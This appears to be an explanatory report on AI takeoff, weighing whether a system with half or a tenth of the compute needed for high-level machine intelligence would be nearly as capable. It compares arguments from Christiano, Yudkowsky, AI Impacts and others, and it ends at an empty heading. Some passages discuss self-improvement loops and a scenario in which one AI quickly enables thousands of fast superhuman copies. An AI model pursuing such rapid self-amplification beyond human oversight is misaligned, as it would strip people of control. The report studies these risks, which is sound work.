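# How close AI systems with too little compute can come to high-level machine intelligence

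## The question and the terms it needs

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that employers now pay people to do. Whether it arrives gradually or in a jump depends partly on how capable a system can be with less computing power than HLMI needs. Suppose a laboratory has the right algorithms and data but only half the necessary computing power, or a tenth. Its system might be almost as good as HLMI, but a little less reliable and weak in a few occupations. In that case, a series of nearly sufficient systems would appear before HLMI does. Or the system might be much less capable, able to draft letters but not to run a company. Most of the improvement would then come from the last increase in computing power.

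The question in this form comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. David Manheim introduced the project in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as an attempt to map the hypotheses that debates about catastrophic AI risk depend on, and to turn the map into software that can take probability estimates. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), traces the idea to an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The part about jumps comes from Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (September 2021), the fourth post in the project's series.

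The answer affects how many projects would have HLMI at first and how much warning developers would get. Martin and Eth think that after a jump, only one project would very probably have HLMI at first, because one would presumably get there before the rest. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that under continuous progress developers can try safety measures on weaker systems and have more confidence that the same measures will work on stronger ones.

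### What counts as HLMI

Martin and Eth define HLMI as machines "capable, either individually or collectively, of performing almost all economically-relevant information-processing tasks" that humans perform, or of learning such tasks quickly by human standards. The word "collectively" means that many copies of one system could qualify, as could a set of specialised systems that together cover the tasks. A system that can't yet do a job could also qualify if it could learn it quickly, and the definition doesn't mention price.

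AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, also uses the term HLMI but defines it more strictly. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They told those who got the HLMI question that HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This definition covers every task rather than "almost all", isn't restricted to information processing, and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Hardware prices therefore affect whether a machine qualifies. A machine that does an accountant's job using chips and electricity costing ten times an accountant's wage could meet MTAIR's definition but not the survey's.

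Forecasters' answers also shift a lot with the wording. In the same survey, the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", in which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, only by 2116. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising because the two milestones are so similar, and could not explain it. Dates for "HLMI" from different sources are therefore not automatically interchangeable. From here on, the term has MTAIR's meaning.

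### Compute, algorithms and which comes last

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer carries out. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total used to create a model, when a program adjusts the model's internal numbers over a huge body of data. This happens once per model. Inference compute is the amount used to run the finished model on a task, and it is needed again for every task. Because these quantities are so large, people in the field count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute it needs is one OOM short, and one with half is about 0.3 OOMs short.

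The effect of more compute is partly predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's prediction error as a function of compute, model size or data. In the usual form, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that training can still remove, so the model keeps improving, but by a smaller amount each time. For language models, this is the error in predicting the next piece of text, which is quite different from the ability to do a job. Martin and Eth themselves warned that usefulness need not grow at the same rate as accuracy.

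Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with half as many chips as another, but algorithms twice as efficient, has the same effective compute. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), uses effective compute to measure progress towards human-level AI. His "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and that needed to train AI that can readily do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs).

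In MTAIR's model, each route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a hardware requirement and a software requirement, and leads to HLMI once both are met. The model calculates the hardware available each year by dividing a project's potential budget by the price of computation. HLMI is hardware-limited if the right algorithms exist before there is enough compute, and software-limited if the reverse is true.

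Martin and Eth acknowledge that researchers who use statistical methods can probably trade off new breakthroughs against more compute, and that each breakthrough reduces how much brute force the remaining work requires. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate notation for the compute that a capability requires at a given date and the effective compute that the available infrastructure can supply, and it lets algorithmic progress lower the requirement for the same capability. The compute HLMI needs is therefore a definite amount only for a given state of the algorithms, so asking how close a laboratory could come with half or a tenth of that amount requires holding the algorithms fixed.

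It is also not obvious that hardware will be the last requirement to be met. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. But the estimates were fairly similar across the five inputs, which the surveyors took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver. They also received many answers of 0% and 100%, and suspected that some respondents had misread the question. The survey is weak support for the hardware-limited case, and it measures opinion about the past. This report assumes that case for the sake of argument.

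### How MTAIR arrived at the question

Martin and Eth use "discontinuity" to mean a very large and very sudden jump in AI capabilities, produced by progress much quicker than the earlier trend would imply. The jump need not be a literal break in the curve. CeSIA explains that even very rapid progress is continuous if it follows a pattern that observers could have extrapolated, and that continuity is better thought of as a measure of surprise. Martin and Eth treat self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as a separate question, so the discontinuity they consider is a jump that occurs even without it.

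Such a jump could take AI to HLMI, or from HLMI to something well beyond it. The argument for a jump to HLMI goes as follows.

1. Either hardware or software is the last requirement to fall into place.
2. If it is hardware, then the software already exists before HLMI does, and developers can run it on whatever compute they have.
3. Those earlier systems, with almost enough compute, are either almost as capable as HLMI or they are not.
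4. If they are, capability climbs to HLMI along the trend and there is no jump.
5. A jump therefore requires that ability depart from its existing relation to compute shortly before HLMI, so that a system with somewhat less compute is much less capable.

Martin and Eth give more attention to the software branch, where they ask whether the last piece is a "missing gear", without which the other parts do little, and, if it is not, how many breakthroughs remain. They provisionally define "few" as up to two new paradigms and up to nine smaller advances, and an "intermediate" number as three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 advances. The hardware branch ends in a single node, which they say "probably requires much more internal detail addressing under what conditions this is true". For now, they "just assume it has a fixed likelihood for each type of HLMI". They suspected that the answer varies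 with the type, but the model contains no mechanism that would make it vary.

In step 5, Martin and Eth treat "ability departs from its trend" and "a system with somewhat less compute is much less capable" as the same condition, but the second can be true without the first. If every tenfold increase in compute had always turned a system that was hopeless at some large group of occupations into one that was good at them, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute needed for HLMI would be far behind, yet HLMI would not surprise anyone who had followed the trend. The gap between two systems depends on how steeply ability rises with compute, while a discontinuity requires either that this rise gets steeper just before HLMI or that compute itself jumps.

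### Three ways to be short of compute

"Too little compute" covers three different predicaments, and they cost the laboratory different things.

A laboratory with too little *training* compute cannot make the model it intended. It has to train a smaller model, or train on less data, and the result is a worse model. Waiting longer for that model's output may help the user in other ways, but it does not turn the model into the one that the full budget would have produced. Scaling laws describe this kind of shortage, and it is the one that MTAIR's question most naturally brings to mind.

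A shortage of *speed* arises when the model exists but the hardware cannot run it at the intended pace. If the model fits in the machines' memory, a tenth of the compute gives the same answers ten times more slowly. That delay may hardly matter for a mathematical proof, but it amounts to failure in a telephone call or a market trade. A system this slow might do every task in MTAIR's definition if its employers were willing to wait, so whether it meets the definition depends largely on whether "performing" a task includes performing it on time.

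A laboratory with a shortage of *copies* can run its model at full speed, but in too few instances. If it wanted 10,000 instances and has capacity for only 1,000, it produces a tenth of the output it wanted, though each answer is as good as it would have been otherwise. If HLMI is achieved collectively, as the definition allows, this shortage too can delay it.

Recent work makes similar distinctions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* distinguishes what AI software could do from what its owners can deploy, which power, cooling, networking and data centres may limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training compute and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which can become a bottleneck, and adds experimental compute, which researchers use to test new algorithms. A shortage of experimental compute holds back a laboratory's software by delaying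 the discovery of algorithms, so it belongs to the software-limited case even though the laboratory lacks hardware.

### The arithmetic of a shortfall

A simple rule ties these pieces together. It is this reference's own framing and does not come from MTAIR or the other works named above:

capability lost ≈ *s* × log₁₀(compute required ÷ compute available) − *r*

Here *s* is the capability that each tenfold increase in compute adds, and *r* is the capability the laboratory recovers by other means, such as letting a weaker model work on each problem for longer. The logarithm converts the compute shortfall into orders of magnitude (OOMs). On an imaginary test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a laboratory with a tenth of the required compute loses 10 points, and one with half loses about 3. If each recovers 2 points by running its model for longer, the losses fall to 8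 and about 1. The gap between the two laboratories stays the same because both scores rise by the same amount.

The rule best fits a shortage of training compute. If the shortage instead limits how many copies of a system can run, output falls proportionally, so a tenth of the compute yields a tenth of the work. On a logarithmic scale of total output, this is also a loss of one order of magnitude per order of magnitude of compute.

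Most of the dispute is about *s*. The rule treats *s* as constant, but it may not be. If *s* is modest and steady up to HLMI, half the compute gives nearly all of the capability. If *s* rises steeply just below HLMI, halving the compute could remove most of what makes HLMI valuable, which would satisfy step 5 of MTAIR's argument. The value of *s* also depends on what the scale measures, since points on a test and wages saved can give quite different values for the same pair of systems.

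The rule also works in the other direction. If a laboratory's compute suddenly rises tenfold, its capability rises by about *s* once it has put the new compute to use. A sudden increase in compute is therefore enough to make capability jump over time, even if the curve relating the two is smooth. One possible source of such an increase is a hardware overhang, a stock of existing hardware much larger than a new system needs.

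Martin and Eth do not quantify "somewhat less compute", so this report uses one-half and one-tenth of the requirement as its standard cases. Most people would accept half as "somewhat less", and a tenth is about the smallest fraction the phrase could cover. These fractions can also be converted to time before HLMI. If the leading laboratory's compute grew fourfold every year, the laboratory would have half the required amount six months before HLMI and a tenth about twenty months before. With growth of only 50% a year, those intervals would be about twenty months and five and a half years.

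## The view that a system just short of the compute is nearly as capable

People who hold this view expect a laboratory with somewhat less compute than HLMI needs to have a system that does most of what HLMI does, only a little worse. They argue mostly from how people develop technology in general, and rarely from compute alone. They say that inventors usually build a mediocre version of a thing before a good one, and that others use the mediocre version in the meantime.

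### A slightly worse system comes first

The best-known statement of this view is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AI before anybody has an extremely intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. Competitors would use it, and the extremely intelligent AI would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes the essay as revisiting the economist Robin Hanson's earlier arguments and adding new ones.

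Christiano used the argument to predict that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore have to average about 19% a year over four years before it reached 100% in one. In September 2021 he defended the essay against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden jump, in an exchange published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano estimated that world output was then growing by 3–4% a year, so even the gradual path he predicts is very fast by historical standards.

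The essay covers every way a system can be slightly worse, but in the debate Christiano also spoke about scale. He said that models improve continuously as developers scale them up, and that each doubling, or each year of research, makes them more useful fairly smoothly. Whether there is a jump then depends on whether developers build the first version before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and he expects them to build it somewhat before. When hardware is the last requirement, developers can easily build a version that early, because they can run the finished software on too little compute to achieve anything impressive.

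His guesses also allow a rough estimate of the impact of systems with half and a tenth of the required compute, although he did not do this calculation himself. He guessed that once AI output is comparable to human output, AI systems will take about a year to become twice as impactful. With compute growing fourfold each year, a laboratory with half the required compute is six months short of HLMI and one with a tenth is about twenty months short, so their systems would have about 70% and a third of its impact, respectively. These figures attribute the whole yearly doubling to compute. Better algorithms would presumably account for part of it, in which case the missing compute would reduce impact by less than this. Even so, "nearly as capable" describes the system with half the compute much better than the one with a tenth.

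Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper relies on the related assumption that progress will be approximately continuous with respect to inputs such as compute, though it acknowledges possible threshold effects. Continuity in inputs is a weaker claim than continuity over time, because compute itself can increase suddenly.

### Why developers would not leave cheap gains unused

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published around the same time as Christiano's essay, reviews eleven reasons to expect a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the same milestone as HLMI. One is that extra hardware may bring disproportionate gains, as larger brains seem to have done in human evolution. AI Impacts found none of the eleven convincing but considered the question open.

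AI Impacts replies that developers would already have taken such gains. If ten times as much compute turned a mediocre system into an excellent one, for much less than the improvement was worth, developers would buy the compute, and they would have done the same at every earlier stage. By the time any given level of capability existed, they would already be using an extremely large amount of hardware, with no cheap hardware left to add. The exception is when the opportunity appears suddenly, for example because somebody discovers an algorithm that uses hardware far better than any earlier one.

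This is a good argument against a late surprise, but a poor argument that the capability gap is small. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that more hardware brings outsized gains, and if so, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute is far behind. The argument explains why developers would increase compute in steps even if each step brought large gains, but it gives no reason to think that capability rises only slowly with compute.

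### The gun that fires at 500 metres per second

Thresholds are a harder problem for the continuity side. Boats can improve steadily for a long time without reaching the next island, until a slightly better boat gets there. Likewise, the value of AI could jump at some point even if technical progress is smooth.

AI Impacts answers with an imaginary case. Suppose that current guns fire at 100 metres per second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500, but extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. If an ordinary gun sells for $100, one above the threshold would sell for about $10,000, and manufacturers would put a great deal of effort into making one. They would start selling it as soon as they could make it for less than $10,000, perhaps for $9,000, rather than wait until it cost $100 to make. The manufacturer would then make no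 enormous profit, and the buyer would pay a hundred times as much for something a hundred times as useful. Usefulness per dollar would hardly change, even though the speed of the best gun may have jumped from 100 to 500 metres per second.

The group calls this argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The only example it gives in support is nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

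The gun example supports continuity less than it first seems to when applied to compute. If HLMI were worth a hundred times as much as a system just short of it, laboratories would pay for the missing compute long before it was cheap, and HLMI would come early and at great expense. But the system just short of it would still be worth only a hundredth as much. MTAIR's definition of HLMI doesn't include price, so a machine that costs nearly as much as it earns still qualifies. The example therefore allows a jump in technical ability, which is the kind of jump at issue in MTAIR.

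AI Impacts has a better reply to the suspicion that HLMI itself is such a threshold. HLMI is the obvious candidate because it is the point at which machines overtake people, and even a slight advantage over every human worker could be worth a great deal. The reply is that people vary widely in skill and the margin between person and machine differs from task to task, so machines would overtake some workers at some jobs years before others. Unlike the gun example, this reply bears on the capability gap, because it suggests that a system with half the compute would already outdo many people at many tasks. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some dimension that matters everywhere.

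### Copying a new system

A laboratory that has trained one HLMI can run many copies of it with little further effort, so the total amount of machine intelligence in the world might increase sharply soon after the first success, even if the system were only a modest advance.

AI Impacts thinks this rests on a confusion. Almost every product takes much more work to make the first time than to make again, and software is the extreme case, yet jumps do not happen everywhere. A new audio player can spread to a huge number of machines, but people switch gradually because they already have one that is only slightly worse. The group accepts that human-level software would have spread quickly if it had appeared at the time of writing, because it would have been much better than whatever the hardware was then doing. But the jump would already have occurred in the software, and copying would only have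 amplified it.

The reply shows that copying by itself is unlikely to create a jump. But it assumes that the older systems will be good, so it isn't evidence that they will be. If halving the compute removes most of a system's ability, copies of HLMI will replace copies of something much worse, and copying will spread that large difference as easily as it would a small one.

### How often other technologies have jumped

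If AI resembles other technologies, their history gives some idea of how likely a jump is. AI Impacts extrapolates the past trend in a measure of progress and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivered. In 2007, for instance, computer chess ratings jumped by a little over five years' worth. The group uses judgement to decide how to extrapolate. It sets aside measures that go from zero to a positive number, since every new product does that once, and it doesn't expect to learn much from measures that are contrived or that nobody was trying to improve.

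Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare by this standard. When AI Impacts wrote, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It lists nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. It had not finished the investigation and did not say how many trends it had searched, so the list does not yet show how common such jumps are. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post from early 2020, cites more thorough work by the same group as confirming that jumps usually happen where physical facts cause them, as when people switch from one means of travel or communication to another.

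Ten years is also a very high threshold for this question. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. The last tenfold increase before HLMI would count as a ten-year jump only if it added as much capability as a millionfold increase had added before. If it instead added three times as much as earlier tenfold increases did, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would be much further behind than the trend suggested. Yet the jump would equal only about five years of earlier progress, similar to the one in chess. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore evidence against the most extreme late leaps, but it is little evidence against smaller ones that would still matter a lot.

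The same post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, also offers a reason why progress is normally continuous. Most technologies combine many small innovations, and a version that lacks a few of them usually still works to some extent. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The arquebus of the 15th century was easier to use and did more damage than a crossbow, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and rifles came later.

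Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are the post's exceptions. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession (a wind tunnel for testing wing shapes, a light engine and a method of control). There were also few useful stages between not flying and flying. Nuclear weapons were an exception for a physical reason. A chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once, and more effort would not have produced a bomb that half worked. AGI would be so valuable that it is unlikely to be neglected as aeroplanes were, but it could still have a threshold, as nuclear weapons did. Even the normal case applies only partly to a shortage of hardware, because it concerns systems that are missing a few innovations. A laboratory that lacks only compute has all the innovations but has to run them at a smaller scale.

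### The precursor that nobody funds

Yudkowsky grants that, in some sense, a slightly worse AI will very often turn out to have existed beforehand. But when he debated the essay with Christiano, he objected that this system need not be the one whose exciting result leads a board to put $100 million into scaling. People can find the precursor in hindsight even though it changed nothing at the time.

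A laboratory might try the right algorithm with a thousandth of the compute HLMI needs and get results that interest only specialists. If one demonstration then impressed the board, the next system might get a thousand times as much compute. Systems with a tenth or half of the requirement might have been nearly as capable as HLMI, but nobody would have built them. The objection is that even if such systems are possible, they may not come first and people may not use them. It doesn't dispute the relation between compute and capability. MTAIR's conclusion that there will be no jump depends on such systems coming first and people using them.

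Yudkowsky's examples are projects at the edge of a big field. Spending on the Wright brothers' aircraft was tiny compared with all spending on machines for travel, and spending on the first atomic pile was tiny compared with all spending on military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, other companies were investing billions in better software, but he knew of no comparable team with that much computing power that was trying to build a similar system. He takes Christiano's view to require that AI contain no "secrets", a term he borrows from the investor Peter Thiel. On that view, there could be no path to AGI on which somebody spends $1 billion on compute before anybody else has spent $100 million. The same tenfold gap separates a laboratory with a tenth of the required compute from one with all of it.

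Christiano replied that AlphaGo made its jump because a large laboratory had entered a field in which individual programmers had set the records, and that even then the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. Things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He expected that by the time AI is powerful enough to matter, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and the leading projects would have found the easy improvements. He thought that individual projects would go from useless to working all the time when somebody added a missing trick, but not at the frontier. A newcomer with a better method could also overtake the leaders, but Christiano bet that people would adopt the new method while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

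He also asked for precedents, arguing that if an AI prototype can go straight from doing nothing to transforming the world, lesser products should sometimes appear suddenly and earn $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky answered that regulation would keep many such products off the market, because the economy rewards only inventions clever enough to get around the rules. This would explain the missing precedents, but it also makes his view hard to test before the jump comes. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Christiano expected its value to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Steady growth in coding tools would therefore only mildly favour Christiano, since Yudkowsky had not ruled it out.

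Christiano's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's when many laboratories already know that adding compute to a particular method works, because each then has a reason to fund the next step. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when one laboratory has the right method and its small-scale results look ordinary.

### Markets and the size of steps

Competition removes jumps only if investors see a gain coming and are already spending close to what they can afford. Christiano guessed in 2021 that spending on the relevant technologies was perhaps $1 billion a year, and he imagined it growing until the supply of skilled labour was the main limit. He said his case would be weaker, and he and Yudkowsky would be closer to agreement, if research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Investors must also be able to buy compute reasonably quickly. A laboratory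 willing to pay a hundred times as much for the missing chips still has to wait if nobody can make them.

The view also depends on competition wearing down leads, and Christiano's own investments provide a small counterexample in the debate. He thought that the chip designer Nvidia was selling its processors for about ten times what they would fetch without its lead over rivals, and he expected competitors to catch up. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder. Over the previous year he had also moved money from Nvidia into other semiconductor companies, which rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He attributed the lead to Nvidia having historically sold so few chips that its market was hardly worth competing for. One year of share prices is weak evidence, but the case shows that a large technical lead can last longer than a strong believer in competition expects.

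Finally, the steps between one system and the next have to be small. Christiano expects usefulness to rise more or less smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release a product. For example, if each new model uses twice the compute of the last, the final model before HLMI has at least half of what HLMI needs. If each uses ten times as much, the final one may have barely more than a tenth, and the public would see the effect of the whole increase on a single day.

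## The view that a small shortfall in compute can cost most of the capability

People who hold this view think that a laboratory with half the compute HLMI needs might have an AI closer to a clever animal than to a slightly weaker employee. Their main evidence is a comparison between people and chimpanzees, which Christiano considers the best argument against his own position. He says that if the AI just before HLMI resembled a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and a fast transition would probably follow.

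### A brain three or four times as large

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's has about 400. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about 16 billion neurons. Estimates for chimpanzees are usually around six or seven billion, so humans have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison between chimpanzees and humans in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain how they reached the Moon. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but they regard size as the main difference in gross anatomy. If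 brain volume stood for compute, a chimpanzee would have between a quarter and a third of the compute required for HLMI, but could do almost none of the work in MTAIR's definition of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this large loss of capability as a threshold effect, which they illustrate with nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly fewer than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium moves that average smoothly past one without changing the individual neutrons. They think that human ancestors, whose brains grew gradually, crossed at least one such threshold.

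They don't claim to know what the threshold was. It may have been communication, or abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough. So they can't say whether an AI three or four times larger than current ones would cross a similar threshold, or whether that would take a new architecture and a decade of research.

AI models quickly grow by factors like the roughly fourfold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. These figures also count somewhat against the argument. A 1,200-fold increase contains five or six increases of roughly fourfold, and none of them obviously made a difference comparable to the one between chimpanzees and humans. A threshold could still lie ahead, but most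 fourfold increases evidently don't cross one.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects. An AI that needs much of the world's hardware might be just smart enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, all thinking thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. Their argument is a reply to people who had hoped that change would have to be gradual if the smartest AI always needed a large share of the world's computers, because nobody could suddenly run thousands of copies.

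This example, like fission, depends on a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI much as neutrons produce more neutrons. MTAIR excludes self-improvement from its question of how capable a system with somewhat less compute would be. The example shows that a small difference in ability could have enormous consequences if it determined which system could do AI research, but it gives no reason to think that halving the compute would make a large difference to ability.

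### What evolution selected for

AI Impacts replies that evolution does not appear to have selected for the things people are now good at. It favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard it is quite unclear whether people are disproportionately better than earlier hominids. If selection had favoured human-like success instead, it could probably have produced human-like but somewhat less capable animals with chimpanzee-sized brains.

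Christiano similarly replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless to an employer because nothing optimised them to be useful, whereas AI developers optimise their systems for usefulness at every stage. This reply is strong when hardware is the only thing missing, because a laboratory with a quarter of the compute would still train its smaller system on the same kinds of text and tasks as the full-sized one.

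A discussion under the forum post *continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, equally simple changes might transform AI. One commenter answers that such changes must have existed, since people evolved. That leaves open whether AI developers would overlook similar changes for long. Evolution did not select for better scientists, but developers are trying to build them, so they should find such changes sooner. In any case, most such changes would be new software, which a laboratory short only of hardware already has.

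### Language and accumulated knowledge

AI Impacts also doubts that people owe their success mainly to greater individual intelligence. They may owe it instead to language and other ways of thinking as a group. One version of this idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that people are above all better at learning from one another. Its supporters cite tests in which chimpanzees came close to human infants in working memory and in understanding simple physical problems, but fell far behind in imitation. They also point out that people became vastly better than other animals at controlling their surroundings only after accumulating a great deal of knowledge.

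A small difference between brains could have produced a real threshold if it let each generation discover slightly more than it forgot, because knowledge would then keep growing instead of never building up. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear fission. But a language model trained on the internet inherits the knowledge that people have built up, whether or not it could have started the process itself. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this point, saying that language and science may not be thresholds for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

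In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope disputes the related inference that, because evolution built brains that learn much faster than evolution does, AI training will create something inside the model that gains abilities much faster than the training itself can add them. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that a trait's being unusual in modern humans doesn't show that it caused their rise. Children today absorb far more knowledge from earlier generations than young chimpanzees do, but that ability could be a result of the rise. This is a fair objection to confident explanations based on culture, and it applies equally to those based on brain size.

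### Brain size among living people

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems, because they share a basic brain design and nearly all grow up with language. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and *g*, the general factor behind scores on different mental tests. A correlation of that size means brain size accounts for about 9% of the variation in *g*. Yudkowsky also warns of many probable confounders. For example, good childhood nutrition may make a brain both larger and better.

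A weak correlation can still imply large gains from size, because human brains differ so little in size. One standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is about 12% of brain volume. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt extrapolates from the finding that a brain 12% larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Increasing size by 12% about twenty times multiplies it by ten, so a tenfold increase would add about 6 standard deviations, or 90 IQ points. After considering several ways of relating brain size to training compute, Greenblatt estimates a gain of perhaps 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

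If HLMI had the ability of a person with an IQ of 145, Greenblatt's range would put a system with half the compute between about 118 and 136, and one with a tenth between 55 and 115. This is the best quantitative case for the view, and even then a system with half the compute could do most people's jobs, though one with a tenth might be able to do very little.

The numbers also depend on uncertain assumptions. Developers usually train a model ten times larger on about ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times as much compute. If a brain ten times larger corresponds to that whole increase, the gain falls from 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute to 3. On the other hand, a person with a larger brain doesn't get more experience, so the correlation may understate what size and data would achieve together. The correlation may also partly reflect ageing, which shrinks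 brains and lowers IQ for other reasons, and harmful mutations, which may do the same. No healthy adult has a brain close to ten times the size of another's, so the calculation extends a trend far beyond the data, and Greenblatt himself gives it little weight.

The same trend suggests that size does not fully explain the difference between people and chimpanzees. On that trend, a brain with a quarter of the average human volume would correspond to an IQ about 55 points below average. Most people who score that low can still talk, unlike chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the difference between the species probably came mostly from algorithms. He argued that evolution would have taken a much shorter path if making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, four times larger had been enough to produce a human. This fits poorly with his and Soares's later description of the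 human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware.

He still thought brain size mattered more than the number of brains. No number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output, and he guessed that researchers with brains four times as large would often be worth considerably more than four times as many ordinary researchers. If he is right, a laboratory with only enough compute to train a smaller model can't make up for the lost capability by running more copies of it.

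Some people infer steep returns from exceptional individuals instead. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* cites Einstein, who explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity in 1905 while working full-time in a patent office. His brain did not need three times the training compute of an ordinary physics professor's, so his advantage came mostly from something other than compute. The example is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a hardware shortage. One commenter adds that whoever is slightly ahead gets to make the discoveries, so a modest difference in ability looks enormous.

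The biological argument still gives a reason to worry, but mainly about tenfold shortages of compute. The chimpanzee comparison shows that two similar brains can differ hugely in what they achieve, but human and chimpanzee brains differ in algorithms, in what evolution selected for and in access to culture, as well as in size. A laboratory that lacks only half its compute differs from one with the full amount only in compute, the counterpart of brain size.

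### Superintelligence on a gaming computer

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safe, made a different case for a sudden jump in capability. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much compute they get, and that researchers will eventually find an algorithm more like the brain's. In his view, the cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units and runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers.

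He guesses that human-level AI of this kind could run at human speed on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that developers could train it from scratch on similar hardware. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. The approach would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most.

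Byrnes expects few useful systems along the way because brain-like AI, unlike language models, would not get its abilities by imitating human writing. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more. Weak versions of brain-like AI would also attract little attention, since language models could already do the same things.

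Nearly all of this argument is about missing software. If Byrnes is right, the world already has many times the hardware that HLMI needs, so HLMI is software-limited in MTAIR's terms. A laboratory with the right algorithm but only half the necessary compute could make up the shortfall by buying a second graphics card.

One part of the argument concerns compute. Byrnes wouldn't rule out that a single training run could turn a system with no obvious relevance into a superintelligence, perhaps within one week. He expects such a run to last a couple of weeks, so a week before the end the system would have used about half its training compute and might still look unimpressive. Step 5 of MTAIR's argument requires this kind of steep rise in ability, but Byrnes offers it only as the fast end of his range. He supports it with the AlphaZero comparison but gives no measurements.

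### Greenblatt's reply

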